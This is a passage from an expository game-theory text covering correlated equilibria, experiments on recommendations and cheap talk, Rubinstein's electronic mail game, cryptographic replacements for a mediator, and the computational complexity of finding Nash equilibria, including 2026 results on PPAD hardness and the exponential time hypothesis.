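Players in a correlated equilibrium can still miscoordinate. In the earlier model of the coordination game, each player believes with probability 0.9 that the other has made the same choice. These beliefs follow from a common prior that gives probability 0.45 to each of the two matches and 0.05 to each of the two mismatches. The result is a correlated equilibrium in which the players make different choices one time in ten.

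Aumann's argument depends mainly on the common prior. Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016) calls Aumann's defence of it purely formal and finds it hard to give the assumption any substantive meaning. In a 1998 reply to Aumann, the economist Faruk Gul argued that a theory should show how players came to share a prior at some earlier stage. A mediator who publishes the odds is one way to meet this demand, and experience is another. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* presents a learning rule whose long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

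Some authors treat social norms as mediators. According to Hédoin, the economist Herbert Gintis compares a norm to a choreographer who observes a random event and tells each person what to do. Traffic lights fit this description well, though they show both drivers' instructions publicly.

In finite games, requiring that no rule for disobeying recommendations be profitable on average is equivalent to requiring that each recommendation be a best response given what it reveals. Zoble (2026), in *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that the two requirements can differ in some infinite games with irregular payoffs, and whether they do may depend on the axioms of set theory. He favours the second because it ensures that players use only strategies consistent with common belief in rationality.

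### Whether people follow recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested private recommendations with 192 people. In their version of chicken, players got 7 each if both swerved and nothing if both went straight. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Each person played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The computer chose recommendations at random from a distribution the experimenters had announced, and they stressed in the instructions that nobody had to follow the recommendations.

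The experimenters used four distributions of recommendations. The "Nash" distribution gave equal probability to the two pure equilibria. The "good" one gave equal probability to every outcome except the crash, as in Aumann's example. The "bad" one was a correlated equilibrium that gave probability 0.2 to both players going straight. The "very good" one gave probability 0.8 to both players swerving. It was not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to swerve could expect 8 from going straight and about 6.6 from obeying.

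| Recommendations | Payoff if everyone obeys | Obeyed "straight" | Obeyed "swerve" | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.00 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 5.65 |
| Good | 6.33 | 73.5% | 73.2% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 47.7% | 63.1% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 51.1% | 60.8% | 5.35 |
| None | | | | 5.39 |

People who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would have matched a recommendation of "straight" 40 percent of the time and one of "swerve" 60 percent of the time. Obedience was clearly above these rates only for the Nash and good recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations that come from a correlated equilibrium paying more than the available Nash equilibria. The low obedience to the very good recommendations is some evidence that people were not merely trying to please the experimenters.

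Good recommendations should have raised the average payoff to 6.33, but people earned only slightly more than without any, and the differences in earnings between the treatments were not statistically significant. Following the good recommendations was still worthwhile, even with this much disobedience. A driver should go straight only if the other will swerve with a probability above 0.6. At the observed rates, the probability that the other would swerve was about 0.73 for a driver advised to go straight and 0.50 for one advised to swerve.

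People may disobey a mediator because they doubt that others will obey, or because they dislike what the plan gives the other player. Cason and Sharma (2007) separated these explanations in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*. Their participants followed recommendations about 80 percent of the time but were reluctant to follow certain ones. When they played against robots that always obeyed, they followed the plan, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Doubt about the other player therefore explains the disobedience better than dislike of the other player's payoff. In practice, players here don't know each other's conjectures, as Aumann and Brandenburger's condition requires, although everyone knows the mediator's odds.

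### Players who only talk to each other

Without a mediator, players can still tell each other what they intend to do. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if they are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. The economist Joseph Farrell argued in *Communication, Coordination, and Nash Equilibrium* (1988) that they can be useful. A player who announces their part of an equilibrium and expects to be believed has no reason to do otherwise, because it is a best response to what the listener will then do.

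In some games the listener has a further reason to believe the message. In one of Nash's examples, Column prefers the equilibrium (a, α) and Row prefers (b, β). Suppose that only Column can speak. If Column says "α" and Row believes it, Row plays a and Column gets 2 by playing α. If Column meant to play β, it would not say "α", because Row would then play a and Column would lose 4 instead of gaining 1. Column therefore wants Row to believe the message only if it is true. If both players speak at once, each may name a different equilibrium, and they would still have to settle on one.

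Aumann described a game in which this further reason is missing, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990):

| | Column: Safe | Column: Risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Safe** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **Row: Risky** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both playing Risky is the better equilibrium, but Risky is the better choice for a player only if the other will play it with probability above 7/8. A player who intends to play Safe gets 8 if the other plays Risky and 7 otherwise, and so will urge the other to play Risky just as a sincere player would. Aumann argued that the listener therefore learns nothing from the message, and that an agreement to play Risky is not self-enforcing even though both playing Risky is an equilibrium. The argument persuaded Harsanyi, who in 1995 dropped payoff dominance from his theory, where he and Selten had given it priority, and kept only risk dominance.

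Farrell thought the answer might depend on when the speaker decides. A speaker who has already chosen Safe gains by urging the listener to play Risky. But a speaker who has not yet chosen and expects to be believed does best to say "Risky" and then play it, earning 9 instead of 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote in 1996 that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would bring about the better equilibrium anyway. The payoffs don't determine who is right, because listeners can be correct about what speakers do whether they believe the message or ignore it.

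Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the dispute with 252 people in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of each pair marked a slip of paper to say which choice they intended to make. Partners were anonymous and changed at random. In all three versions of the game, a player earned 70 or 80 by choosing Safe and 90 if both players chose Risky. A player who chose Risky alone earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In one treatment, senders wrote the message before choosing. In another, they chose first and the receivers knew this.

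| Treatment | Messages for Risky | Risky choices | Both chose Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | | 35% | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the last row, which covers the prisoner's dilemma, the message and the choice were to cooperate rather than to play Risky. Senders in the prisoner's dilemma readily promised to cooperate but seldom did, so a habit of keeping promises can't explain why messages worked in the other game. Players in that game seem to have expected to be believed and acted accordingly.

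In the version with a payoff of 0, which is Aumann's game with the payoffs multiplied by ten, senders announced Risky 89 times and followed through 79 times, or 88.8 percent. This only just justified trusting them, because Risky was worthwhile for receivers only if senders followed through more than 87.5 percent of the time. Receivers played Risky after 85 of the 89 messages. Aumann's claim that such a message conveys no information is therefore wrong about these players, although he correctly described the incentive to mislead.

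Farrell was right that the order of decisions would matter. When senders chose their actions before writing their messages, two of the six groups played Risky almost throughout, two soon played Safe almost throughout, and two remained divided. Under the strictest statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from play without messages. The payoffs give no clear reason why the order should matter, but Charness suggests that a message written after the choice draws attention to the sender's interest in sending it.

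How well talk works depends on the setting. In 1997, Clark, Kay and Sefton had both players send messages in a similar game. Their players announced the risky choice 81 percent of the time but made it only 42 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send messages, people made the risky choice 90 percent of the time. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, but Charness's players also wrote on paper instead of using a computer, and came from a different population.

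By contrast, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had found in 1992 that messages helped players reach the better equilibrium. In the later rounds of their game, no pairs reached it without messages, 53 percent did when one player sent messages, and 90 percent did when both did. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to that game, because a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the other did.

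### Messages that may not arrive

Even honest players can fail to coordinate if their messages sometimes get lost. In Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players each choose A or B. A is the right choice for both under normal conditions, but with a probability $p$ below 1/2 conditions are unusual and B is right. If both make the right choice, each gets $M$, and if both make the wrong one, each gets nothing. If they choose differently, the player who chose B loses $L$, which is more than $M$, and the other gets nothing.

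Only Row observes the conditions. If they are unusual, Row's computer automatically sends a message to Column's, which automatically confirms it. Row's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/100, the two computers together send an average of 100 messages, including the lost one.

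Rubinstein proved by induction that if Row plays A in normal conditions, both players choose A in equilibrium, however many messages they have exchanged.

1. If Column has received nothing, either conditions are normal, with probability $1-p$, or they are unusual and the first message failed, with probability $p\varepsilon$. Normal conditions are more likely, and Row plays A in them. Column therefore plays A, since B would probably lose $L$.
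2. If Row has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message failed, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The first is more likely, since its share of the total is $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which exceeds 1/2. Column has then received nothing and plays A by step 1. Choosing B would lose $L$ with a probability above 1/2 and gain at most $M$ otherwise, so Row plays A.
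3. If Column has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it is more likely that the confirmation failed than that Row's next message did. Row is then in the position of step 2 and plays A, so Column plays A too.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. After fifty confirmations, both players know that B is right, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. But the number of levels is always finite, so the fact never becomes common knowledge. A reliable public announcement would make it common knowledge at once, and both players choosing B would then be an equilibrium.

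Much of the difficulty comes from the confirmations themselves. Suppose Row's computer sends a single message and Column's doesn't reply. Row then believes that the message arrived with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If Column plays B on receiving it, Row expects $(1-\varepsilon)M - \varepsilon L$ from B, which is positive when $\varepsilon$ is small. With automatic confirmations, the exchange must end with one player missing an expected reply, and that player thinks it more likely than not that their own last message failed to arrive.

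Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, made messages voluntary and costly, and found an equilibrium in which players send only one message and coordinate whenever it arrives. In another equilibrium, players ignore messages. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and in some arrangements with more than two players, and suggests that it may also hold when players can choose whether to communicate.

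The induction also requires players to reason through as many steps as there were messages. Few people in Nagel's guessing games reasoned beyond three steps, which makes it doubtful that players would do this. Someone who expects the other player to choose B after ten confirmations should choose B too. In the experiment on common and almost common knowledge of assignments, most people reached the better equilibrium in both conditions, which fits this view.

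### Conversation in place of a mediator

The mediator in chicken draws the outcome at random and keeps each driver's instruction secret from the other. Two drivers can make the random draw themselves by talking. Each names Heads or Tails at the same moment, and Row goes straight if the two match. Neither can influence the odds if the other picks at random. But they can't keep the instructions secret this way, because both hear the whole conversation. Their choices afterward must be an equilibrium of the original game, so talk alone gives them only lotteries over equilibria, and their expected payoffs add up to at most $28/3$.

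With more people, private conversations can provide the secrecy. In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992), Imre Bárány proved that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions of whole numbers. A simplified scheme for chicken, with two helpers who have no stake in the game, shows how this is possible:

1. Row and Column privately agree on a position from 1 to 3.
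2. The helpers write the three permitted outcomes on three cards and privately agree on a random order for them.
3. Both helpers send Row a list of Row's instructions in that order, and send Column a list of Column's.
4. Row and Column each follow the instruction at the position they agreed on.

The helpers don't know the position, so they can't choose the outcome or find out what it is. Row and Column chose the position before seeing any list, so they can't steer the outcome either. Row learns only Row's own instructions, so if the one at the chosen position is to swerve, Row can't tell which of two cards applies. Each driver receives the same list twice, so a helper who lies alone produces a mismatch, though two who colluded could send any lists they liked. Bárány's protocol must do more, because all the participants are players with their own interests and instructions. It assumes that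 pairs can talk without others overhearing and that players depart from the protocol only one at a time.

Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin replaced the mediator for two players in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000). In outline, Row encrypts both instructions on each card, shuffles the cards and sends them to Column, who picks one but can't read it. Column disguises Row's encrypted instruction, so that Row can't tell which card it came from, and sends it back for Row to decrypt. Column also adds a secret number to its own instruction while it is still encrypted. Row decrypts the result, which looks random, and returns it, and Column subtracts the number to recover the instruction. At each stage the players prove that they have followed the rules without revealing anything else.

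Following this protocol is an equilibrium only if neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption, and even then a player might gain a negligible amount by guessing. One player may also learn an unwelcome instruction first and abandon the exchange. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin deter this by threatening to hold the quitter to the lowest payoff that the other player can impose. In chicken, the threat is to go straight, which leaves the quitter with at most 2, while obeying an instruction to swerve earns 4 on average. The threat is credible there because going straight is also the best response to a quitter who swerves. In other games, the punishment might also hurt the punisher, and a player who foresaw this might not fear the threat.

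Both protocols also require the players to agree on a distribution beforehand. In chicken, each player prefers a distribution in which they go straight more often. The protocols can draw fairly from either player's preferred distribution, but the players must settle on one themselves.

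## How hard an equilibrium is to compute

A coordinator who wants to recommend an equilibrium must first find one, and so must a player who knows everyone's payoffs and tries to work out alone what they will all do. A little algebra is enough for matching pennies, but the algebra gets harder as games grow, and nobody has found a method that is fast for every large game.

### Nash's poker game

In his 1951 paper, Nash solved a small poker game with three players. Each player antes two chips and receives one card, equally likely to be high or low. The players take turns, and each may pass or open by betting two more chips. Once someone opens, the others can call or drop out, and the highest hands that bet share the pot. If nobody opens, the players take back their antes.

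Nash described the players' behaviour with fourteen probabilities, such as the second player's probability of calling on a low card. He showed that ten of them are zero in equilibrium, then solved equations for the other four. The first player's probability $\alpha$ of opening on a high card satisfies $5\alpha^2 - 21\alpha + 6 = 0$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{21 - \sqrt{321}}{10} \approx 0.308.$$

The first player never opens on a low card. If the first player passes, the second opens on a high card with probability 0.826 and on a low one with probability 0.044. If both pass, the third player bluffs on a low card with probability 0.635.

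All the payoffs and the odds of the deal are fractions, but the square root of 321 is irrational, so no fraction equals $\alpha$. The game has no other equilibrium, so a computer that stores numbers as fractions can only approximate this one.

An equilibrium becomes harder to compute when a game has a third player. In a two-player game, Row's expected payoffs depend only on Column's probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. The conditions that make Row indifferent between strategies are therefore linear equations, and if the payoffs are fractions, some equilibrium has probabilities that are fractions too. With three players, the equations contain products of two opponents' probabilities, and their solutions can contain roots. Nash expected that only approximate methods might be feasible for much more complex games.

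### Following a path

For two players, trial and error works in principle. The procedure is to choose a set of pure strategies for each player, find probabilities that make each player indifferent among the strategies in their own set, and check that no unused strategy does better. There are about a million pairs of sets to try if each player has 10 pure strategies, and about $10^{30}$ if each has 50.

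Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a more direct method in 1964. By Nash's test, a profile is an equilibrium if every pure strategy is either unused or a best response. Their method exempts one strategy from this condition and enforces it for all the others. In matching pennies, suppose that Row's heads is exempt:

1. Row shows heads for certain, and Column responds with tails. Row's heads is now in use without being a best response, which the exemption allows. Row's best response is tails.
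2. Row shifts probability from heads to tails. When the two reach 1/2 each, heads becomes a best response for Column as well.
3. Column shifts probability from tails to heads. When the two reach 1/2 each, heads becomes a best response for Row. The exemption is no longer needed, and the players are in equilibrium.

In general, each shift continues until a strategy drops out of use or a new one becomes a best response, and this determines the next shift. In a non-degenerate game the path never branches, so, like the walk through rooms and doors, it can't return to an earlier point. Since it has finitely many corners, it must end at an equilibrium. The exempt strategy determines which one. In the coordination game, exempting either player's strategy 1 leads to both choosing 1, exempting either player's strategy 2 leads to both choosing 2, and no choice of exempt strategy leads to the mixed equilibrium.

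In 2006 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed two-player games in which the number of steps on the path grows exponentially with the number of strategies, whichever strategy is exempt. The method is therefore not efficient in the sense computer scientists usually use, which is that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

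Zero-sum games are much easier. A mixed strategy guarantees Row at least $v$ if it earns at least $v$ against each of Column's pure strategies. These conditions are linear inequalities, and linear programming finds the largest possible $v$ in polynomial time. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are also linear inequalities, so a mediator with the full payoff table can quickly find one, even one with the highest total payoff.

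### Problems that always have a solution

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 to capture searches like following the Lemke–Howson path. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives the standard definition, which starts from a problem called End-of-Line. The input is two circuits, $S$ and $P$, that each take a string of $r$ bits and return another. $S$ gives a string's proposed successor and $P$ its proposed predecessor. Two strings are linked if $S$ takes the first to the second and $P$ takes the second back to the first. Every string then has at most one successor and one predecessor, so the links form separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros has a successor but no predecessor, so it begins a line that must end somewhere. The task is to find the end of that line, or either end of any other line.

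With 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ strings, but the description of the circuits may fit on a few pages. Following the line from the start could take nearly as many steps as there are strings. A faster algorithm would have to find the end by examining the circuits.

A search problem belongs to PPAD if it always has a solution and some polynomial-time procedure translates it into End-of-Line and translates the answer back. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD translates into it in the same way. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

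Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that this holds even for two players. Both full papers appeared in 2009. With three or more players, the result applies to finding a very accurate approximation, because the exact probabilities may be irrational.

Nash's proof and the counting proof of Brouwer's theorem indicate how to translate a game into End-of-Line. Translating End-of-Line into a game is the hard part. The first step is to draw the lines as thin tubes inside a cube and define a continuous map that moves points along the tubes and has fixed points only near the ends that count as solutions. The second step is to build a game that carries out the map's arithmetic, with each number represented by the probability that some player chooses 1 rather than 0.

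A small group of players can copy such a number. Suppose player X chooses 1 with probability $x$, and we want player Y to do the same. A third player, W, bets on X or Y and wins 1 if that player chooses 1. Y wins 1 by choosing 1 when W bets on X, or by choosing 0 when W bets on Y. Let $y$ be the probability that Y chooses 1. If $y < x$, W would bet on X and Y would always choose 1, so $y$ would be 1, which contradicts $y < x$. If $y > x$, W would bet on Y and Y would always choose 0, so $y$ would be 0, which contradicts $y > x$. So $y = x$ in equilibrium.

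If a winning bet on X pays only 1/2, the same reasoning gives $y = x/2$. If the bet on X wins only when both X and another player Z choose 1, it gives $y = xz$. Groups of players like these can perform the whole calculation, and feeding its output back in as its input makes every equilibrium encode a fixed point. The last step replaces the small players with a few players who each act for many of them. Chen, Deng and Teng did this with two players.

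PPAD-completeness is strong evidence, but not proof, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then PPAD problems are quick to solve too. An equilibrium is quick to check because Nash's test requires only a list of comparisons.

A coordinator who wants a good equilibrium, rather than just any equilibrium, has a harder task. An equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff may not exist. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has one is NP-complete, which places the problem among the hardest in NP.

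### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

With all payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a profile is an approximate equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. Finding one is still PPAD-complete if the error has to shrink like one over a power of the game's size, so most work concerns fixed errors.

A short method by Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou achieves an error of 1/2. Li and Li (2026) use it as an illustration in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. The method starts with any strategy $x$ for Row, then finds a best response $y$ for Column to $x$ and a best response $x'$ for Row to $y$. Row plays $x$ and $x'$ with probability 1/2 each, while Column plays $y$. Row can gain at most 1/2 by switching strategies, because half the time Row is already playing a best response.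 Column can also gain at most 1/2, because $y$ is a best response to $x$, which Row plays half the time.

Successive polynomial-time algorithms for two-player games lowered the guaranteed maximum error from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393. The last of these guarantees, by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, stood for fifteen years before others refined it to 1/3. Their method adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of the two gains the players could make by changing strategy. When no small adjustment reduces it further, the method combines the resulting strategies with others to produce the final profile. Better analysis could not have improved the guarantees of 0.3393 and 1/3, because each algorithm's error reaches its guaranteed maximum on some games.

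In October 2026, Li and Li reached about 0.3095 by keeping the descent and changing how the final strategies are mixed. They used OpenAI's Codex to generate candidate algorithms and develop the proof. Their algorithm is deterministic and builds on the one by Tsaknakis and Spirakis, who had suggested that progress might need a radically different and possibly randomised approach.

An error of 0.3095 is large. Suppose we halve the payoffs in the coordination game so that they lie between 0 and 1. If both players choose by tossing a coin, each can gain at most 0.125 by changing strategy, so tossing coins easily meets the guarantee even though both players have an obvious reason to change.

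Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Mehta found in 2003 that any fixed error, however small, is possible in somewhat more than polynomial time. Start from an exact equilibrium of a game in which each player has $N$ pure strategies. Draw a sample of strategies from Column's mixture and let Column play the sampled strategies in equal proportion. With a sample of order $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$, the payoffs of all of Row's pure strategies stay close to what they were. The same works with the roles reversed, so some pair of samples is an approximate equilibrium. An algorithm can find such a pair without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying every pair of samples of that size, which takes time

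$$N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

Computer scientists call such running times quasi-polynomial when $\varepsilon$ is fixed, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the game's size. The method is of little practical use. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives samples of about 690 strategies if we ignore constant factors. There are more such samples than sets of strategies a player could use, so searching through the sets would be quicker in a game of this size.

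### Why faster approximation is unlikely

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium to within some fixed error requires quasi-polynomial time if a hypothesis called ETH for PPAD is true. Under this hypothesis, solving End-of-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(M)}$, where $M$ is the length of the circuits' description. The tilde allows the exponent to fall below $M$ by a factor of some power of $\log M$. Rubinstein's error is a small constant, and the complexity for two players is still unknown for errors between it and 0.3095.

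*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) studies errors that shrink as the game grows. Halving the error quadruples the sampling algorithm's exponent. Earlier lower bounds did not rule out an algorithm whose exponent only doubles. Golowich proved that no algorithm can avoid the fourfold increase, up to lower-order terms, as long as the error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

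His proof refines a technique for turning a game with many players into a game with two. Suppose the original game has about $m$ players with two strategies each, and each player's payoff depends on at most three others. Each of the two new players names a block of about $\sqrt m$ old players and a strategy for everyone in it, so each has roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt m}$ strategies. Their payoffs depend on the links between the two blocks. Two random blocks share about one link on average, which is enough to make the payoffs informative. If the original game takes $2^m$ steps to solve, the new one takes $2^m = N^{\log_2 N}$, which is quasi-polynomial in $N$.

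When the error is smaller, the two players can detect weaker payoffs, so the blocks can be smaller. But small blocks of equal size share very few links, so Golowich gives one player a few large blocks and the other many small ones, and limits the first player to a small set of strategies for each large block. This keeps $N$ small without weakening the payoffs too much.

An approximate equilibrium of the two-player game ensures only that most of the original players are close to a best response. The technique therefore works only if finding strategies that achieve this is already hard. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that it is hard, and the conjecture became known as PCP for PPAD. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses the same conjecture to show that a type of market equilibrium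 is hard to compute even when the allowed error stays fixed as the market grows.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, a preprint dated 25 September 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model, lists it as a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that the company released 722 such manuscripts on the night of 6 October. "Quasilinear" means that the translation lengthens a problem by little more than a constant factor, so an exponential lower bound still holds after translation. Golowich had assumed both PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD, and only ETH for PPAD is still unproved.

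For $k$ players, a known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of $1 - 1/k$, which gets worse as $k$ grows. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, under ETH for PPAD, no fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players. For any such error, there is a number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. If the error is 0.9, that number must be more than ten, because the known algorithm achieves 0.9 with ten players.

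The proof converts a hard game into one with more players, each of whom chooses a sequence of pure profiles of the original game. A filter checks the sequences round by round and penalises profiles made up of strategies that do poorly against what the players have chosen overall. A player gets 1 if their sequence escapes every penalty and 0 otherwise. The filter is strict enough that the average payoff is always close to 0. If no round yields an approximate equilibrium of the original game, every player could gain nearly 1 by switching to a sequence that almost certainly escapes. So for any profile of the new game in which players can gain at most 0.9, say, by switching, some round yields an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

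### The hypothesis that survived

The original exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, concerned a different problem called 3SAT. The task is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three things to hold. ETH was the claim that this takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some positive constant $c$. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October 2026, and a day later Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a computer-checked proof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of these algorithms as

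$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The new algorithms also apply to End-of-Line, because we can rewrite it as a satisfiability problem of similar size. But they reduce the exponent only by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$, which doesn't refute ETH for PPAD. As Deng and colleagues point out, the tilde in the hypothesis's exponent already permits savings of this kind. An algorithm that reduced the exponent from $M$ to $M^{0.99}$ would refute the hypothesis.

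### Players who know only their own payoffs

If each player knows only their own payoffs, they must exchange information before anyone can find an equilibrium. The lower bounds on how many bits they need to send don't depend on any conjecture, and they hold even if the players can compute anything instantly.

According to *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), two players who each have $n$ pure strategies need to exchange on the order of $n^2$ bits to find an exact equilibrium, about as many as one player would need to send an entire payoff table with simple entries. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that $s$ players who each have two strategies need on the order of $2^s$ bits. Their proof uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities have exponentially long descriptions, so it left open whether finding an approximate equilibrium might take far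 fewer bits.

In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved a lower bound on how much players must communicate to find an approximate equilibrium. As Tim Roughgarden explains in his lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), for small fixed errors, two players with $N$ strategies each must exchange at least on the order of $N^c$ bits, for some constant $c > 0$. This holds even if the players may randomise, need to succeed only half the time, and only one of them has to learn the answer. Mika Göös and Rubinstein raised the bound to $N^{2-o(1)}$ in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018), so players can do little better than send their full payoff tables.

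The sampling argument shows that a list of about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ strategies for each player describes an approximate equilibrium, and naming each strategy takes about $\log N$ bits. In large games, a coordinator who already knew the equilibrium could therefore announce it in a tiny fraction of the bits that the players must exchange to find it themselves. The lower bounds on this communication also limit how quickly players can learn an equilibrium by watching one another play.

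### Can players reach what computers can't find?

Some computer scientists conclude that equilibrium is a poor prediction wherever it is hard to compute. Kamal Jain remarked that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. If players always reached equilibrium within a reasonable time, by steps a computer could imitate, then imitating them would be a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium in every game. So if PPAD problems have no fast algorithms, no such process can reach equilibrium that quickly in every game.

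The hardness results don't imply that players will fail to reach an equilibrium in a particular game. They describe how the computing time grows as games get larger, and they concern the hardest games of each size. Players who face the same game for generations may also have far more time than an algorithm is allowed. Once they reach an equilibrium, they stay there as long as none of them sees a better strategy, which is easy to check.

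Hard games may also be rare. In 2007, Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that a large two-player game whose payoffs are independent random numbers very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few strategies. A search that starts with the smallest sets of strategies therefore usually finds an equilibrium quickly.

However, adding a little noise to the payoffs would not make the hard games easy to solve. If we change every payoff in a game by at most 0.001, any equilibrium of the new game is an approximate equilibrium of the old one, with an error of at most 0.002. An algorithm that solved slightly altered games quickly would therefore quickly approximate equilibria of the originals, and approximating them is PPAD-complete when the allowed error shrinks with the size of the game.

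The games people play are neither random nor designed to be hard, and many have a structure that makes an equilibrium easier to find. Some can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. Others have an equilibrium in pure strategies, which a search through the cells of the payoff table finds quickly. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and in 2015 a team led by Michael Bowling computed a very close approximation to an equilibrium of one popular form with more than ten trillion decision points. But some kinds of structure are not enough, since the hard games that Deng and colleagues construct treat all players alike and have only 0 and 1 as payoffs.

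Results about how running time grows can also make games of realistic size seem easier or harder to solve than they are. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for satisfiability is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes anything a computer could store. Conversely, a problem that takes exponential time in general may be easy at the sizes people meet. The computational objection is therefore strongest for large games with many players and no helpful structure, especially if the players don't know one another's payoffs.

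## Reaching equilibrium by repeated adjustment

People who play the same game many times may gradually reach an equilibrium without computing it, by noticing which strategies work well. Nash described such a process in his 1950 thesis, in the first of his two interpretations of equilibrium, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation.

### Large populations

Nash imagined a separate population of participants for each position in a game. In matching pennies, one population supplies the Row players and another the Column players, and each play matches a randomly chosen person from each. The participants only "accumulate empirical information" about how well each pure strategy does, and they need not know the structure of the game or reason about it.

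Kuhn and colleagues reproduce the following argument. Let $s_i(a)$ be the share of population $i$ that uses the pure strategy $a$. The players are drawn independently at random, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of the shares. The shares therefore work like mixed strategies, and a person in position $i$ who uses $a$ earns $p_{ia}(s)$ on average. People with enough experience learn these averages and use only the strategies with the highest average. Every strategy in use is then a best response, so by Nash's test the shares form an equilibrium.

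In this account, no player has to randomise. In matching pennies, half of the Row population can always show heads and the other half can always show tails. Players also don't have to know what the others want or expect.

But Nash assumed that each pure strategy has "a stable average frequency" in its population. Without that assumption, the averages people have learned may be out of date, and acting on them further changes the share of players using each strategy. If 60 percent of Row players show heads, Column players learn that tails pays better and switch to it, which gives Row players a reason to switch too. Nash's argument shows that populations can settle only at an equilibrium, but whether they settle depends on how people adjust.

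### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed a definite rule of adjustment in 1949, as a way to compute solutions of zero-sum games. Each player keeps a count of the opponent's past choices and plays a best response to their frequencies, as if the opponent were drawing every choice from one fixed mixture. The rule is now known as fictitious play. In matching pennies, suppose that both players begin with heads, and that a player who is indifferent repeats the previous choice:

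| Round | Row | Column | Row's heads so far | Column's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
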